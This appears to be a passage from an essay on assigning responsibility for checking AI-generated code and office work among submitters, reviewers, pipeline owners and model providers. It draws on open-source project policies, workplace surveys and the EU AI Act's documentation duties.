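One approach from the economics of accident law is to assign the duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose one change in five contains a fault that takes later developers five hours to repair. The table gives invented figures for four possible checks.

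| Who checks the change | Time spent | Faults caught | Later time saved, per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter who understands it | 20 minutes | 80% | 48 minutes |
| Submitter who doesn't | 20 minutes | 20% | 12 minutes |
| Reviewer, with no check by the submitter | 60 minutes | 80% | 48 minutes |
| Reviewer, after a submitter who understands it | 60 minutes | 80% of the rest | 10 minutes |

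Only the check by a submitter who understands the change saves more time than it takes. It takes the submitter 20 minutes and saves someone else 48, so a submitter who considers only their own time will skip it. A duty to check corrects this. The figures also depend on how serious the fault could be. If it could pay refunds twice and take 50 hours to put right, a reviewer's check would save 96 minutes even after a careful submitter's check, which is more than the 60 minutes it would take.

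### Placing the duty on the submitter

Open-source projects have mostly made the submitter responsible. LLVM, a project that builds compilers and related tools, lets contributors use any AI tool but requires them to read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to. The contributor counts as the author, is "fully accountable", and must be able to answer questions during review. They should also be confident that the change is "a good use of scarce maintainer time". LLVM had no formal policy until it adopted this rule, after an increase in poor AI-assisted contributions during 2025.

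The Linux kernel project uses its existing sign-off to make a person responsible for AI-generated code. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The project's *AI Coding Assistants* rules bar AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify it. The signer must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it. Later maintainers rely on that review for protection, because the certification itself concerns the code's origin.

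In its rules, the Linux kernel project also asks contributors to name the AI tools they used. In July 2026, a patch on the project's mailing list proposed deleting that requirement but keeping the submitter's responsibilities. A project can reasonably treat disclosure and responsibility separately, because a bad change takes as long to repair whether or not its author discloses using AI. Disclosure may still help a reviewer decide where to look.

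Stenberg (2025), in *AI guidelines*, proposed a policy on AI for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because of the rising number of worthless AI-written reports of security flaws. These reports were a particular concern for him as curl's founder because maintainers can't safely ignore one until someone has investigated it.

webpack, which makes a tool for packaging web code, calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution", because it takes design and review work from maintainers. This is the externality that Baltes and colleagues describe.

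Office workers seem to want much the same rule. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when colleagues sent them AI-assisted work. Of the roughly 990 whose answers they analysed, 63.6% said the sender should read and verify the work first, and 21.8% said the sender should understand it well enough to explain it. Only 11.9% mentioned disclosing the use of AI. Some objected to the label "please verify", which hands the checking to the recipient. The question was open-ended, so people who didn't mention a duty may still have agreed with it. The respondents also all worked for one company, which sells AI tools.

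The best argument for holding the submitter responsible is that they know most about how the work was produced. They wrote the instructions, can see the agent's log and may remember what the agent tried first. They also control how much they submit. Even a short check by the submitter can prevent several recipients from each having to find the same fault.

That argument is weaker when an agent did nearly everything. Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, warns that people tend to overestimate how well they understand code an agent wrote, even after checking it. *On Autopilot?* found that 67.5% of the pull requests people made with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Many submitters may therefore resemble the one in the table who spends 20 minutes to save 12. Requiring them to explain the change would expose some of them, though an agent can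 write that explanation too.

Submitters can also leave. The person who added euros may have no connection with the shop six months later, and "full responsibility" then has little consequence beyond a poor reputation. Open-source projects have few alternatives to holding the submitter responsible, because they can't train strangers or choose the tools those people use. A company can do both, so it has less reason to hold only the submitter responsible.

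### Placing the duty on the reviewer

A reviewer may know things that the submitter and the agent don't. The shop's maintainer, for example, knows a third currency is coming and can see that eleven copies of a formula will make that currency harder to add. The reviewer also has some distance from the work and is often the last person who can stop it before others build on it. If nobody has to answer for the decision to merge, a reviewer under pressure has little reason to read closely.

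But a reviewer doesn't control how much work arrives. Making the reviewer solely responsible also gives the submitter less reason to check the work, because the reviewer will have to answer for anything that gets through. At the company studied by He and colleagues, more submissions led mainly to more silent approvals. Every one of those approvals would have satisfied a rule that each change needs one human approval.

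Automated reviewers can handle the volume and may catch faults that a tired person misses, but they don't remove people's responsibility for the check. Among the Microsoft employees, 87 said that someone must remain accountable for the check, or that its depth should match the stakes. One complained about colleagues who ran a generic AI review that the employee could have run without them. When an automated reviewer approves a change and no person looks at it, responsibility passes in practice to whoever decided that such changes could go through, who is rarely named on the pull request.

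### Placing the duty on the owner of the pipeline

The owner is whoever decides how the stages fit together, usually a manager or executive in a company. Owners choose the agents, set the targets, and decide how many reviewers there are and which changes need review. Only they are in a position to connect the coding agent's output with the hours a developer spends on it six months later. The company that doubled its pull requests had set a target for merged changes. That measure recorded the extra output but not the loss of human review, and no single submitter or reviewer could have changed it.

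Niederhoffer and colleagues similarly argue that workslop is a management failure. In their survey, 41% of employees said leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. People who felt competent and in control of the tools were half as likely to produce workslop, and trust within the team was associated with 61% less of it. The survey was taken at one time, so these associations may not be causal. Managers may trust people who already do good work, for example. BetterUp, the company behind the diagnosis, also has a commercial interest in it. Robichaux is its chief executive, Niederhoffer is its chief scientist, and it sells coaching to the leaders it blames. Even so, the records from He and colleagues independently show that decisions at the top change how much checking happens at lower levels.

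Holding owners responsible also has drawbacks. Owners seldom read individual changes, so they find out about a bad handoff late, if at all. An owner who has to answer for every fault may order a review of every change, including those that take longer to check than they would to repair. Responsibility can become so general that nobody in the organisation feels obliged to fix a particular file.

#### When the chain crosses between companies

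The shop probably builds its agents on another company's model and can't see how that company trained it. The EU's AI Act places part of the duty on the model's provider. Under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models must prepare documentation, keep it up to date, and make it available to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act.

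In effect, the law requires a structured handoff note, and an annex sets its minimum contents. These include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use rules, the tools needed to integrate it, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data.

The maximum input size illustrates this division of duty. In the earlier example of a failed help page, the shop's software might have cut the bank's documentation from the verifier's prompt because the prompt was too long. If the provider had given the wrong limit, it would have failed in its duty. If the limit was correct and the shop's software ignored it or dropped the wrong page, the shop would have been responsible for preventing the problem.

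The documentation describes the model and doesn't cover the quality of any particular output. A provider could meet every item on the list while its model kept pasting formulas into eleven files. The Act also lets providers protect trade secrets, and it exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. A firm that builds on a model therefore has to test whether its own recipients can use the results.

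### Blame without the time or power to check

A rule that names a human reviewer can make an automated system look controlled while changing very little. When the system fails, the person nearest to it may take the blame for something they could barely influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

On the team that Baltes and colleagues describe, each reviewer had five pull requests a day, which would take most of the day at an hour per review. If the load doubled, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer would have 48 minutes per pull request in an eight-hour day and no time for other work. A reviewer who approved changes unread under those conditions would be breaking a rule that was impossible to follow.

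Checking also has no natural end, a point that Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, makes in an article covered by *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It’s Erasing Any Productivity Gains* (Wilkins, 2026). A writer generally knows when a draft is good enough, but a person checking someone else's draft doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. After a failure, people can always say that the reviewer should have looked longer.

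A recipient's power to refuse poor work matters as much as the time it takes to fix. In *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck*, MacLellan (2025) quotes a project manager who felt unable to send back poor AI-generated work from a supervisor and redid it instead. An open-source maintainer can close a stranger's pull request with little risk, but an employee may not be able to refuse the boss's report or delay a release that the company has already promised.

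The objection is strong against naming a reviewer and changing nothing else, but less convincing as a reason to name nobody, because recipients would then have no one to ask about the work and no one would have a particular reason to check it. The AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, suggest a reasonable condition. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Most code review falls outside those provisions, but a company could adopt the condition voluntarily.

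For the shop, a workable division of responsibility would give each party a duty it can carry out. The submitter would read the agent's code, run the tests and explain the change. The reviewer would answer for a stated list of checks, such as whether the currency formula exists in only one place, and could return any change that arrived without an explanation. The owner would limit how many changes each reviewer receives and decide which ones may skip human review. The owner would also answer for any fault that got through because reviewers had more work than they could read or because the list left out that kind of fault.

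The owner would also pay for repairs that nobody could have assigned in advance. The developer who finds the eleven copies while adding a third currency could record the extra afternoon of work against the original euro change. The cost would then appear in the budget of the team that chose the coding agent, even if the person who submitted the code had left months before.
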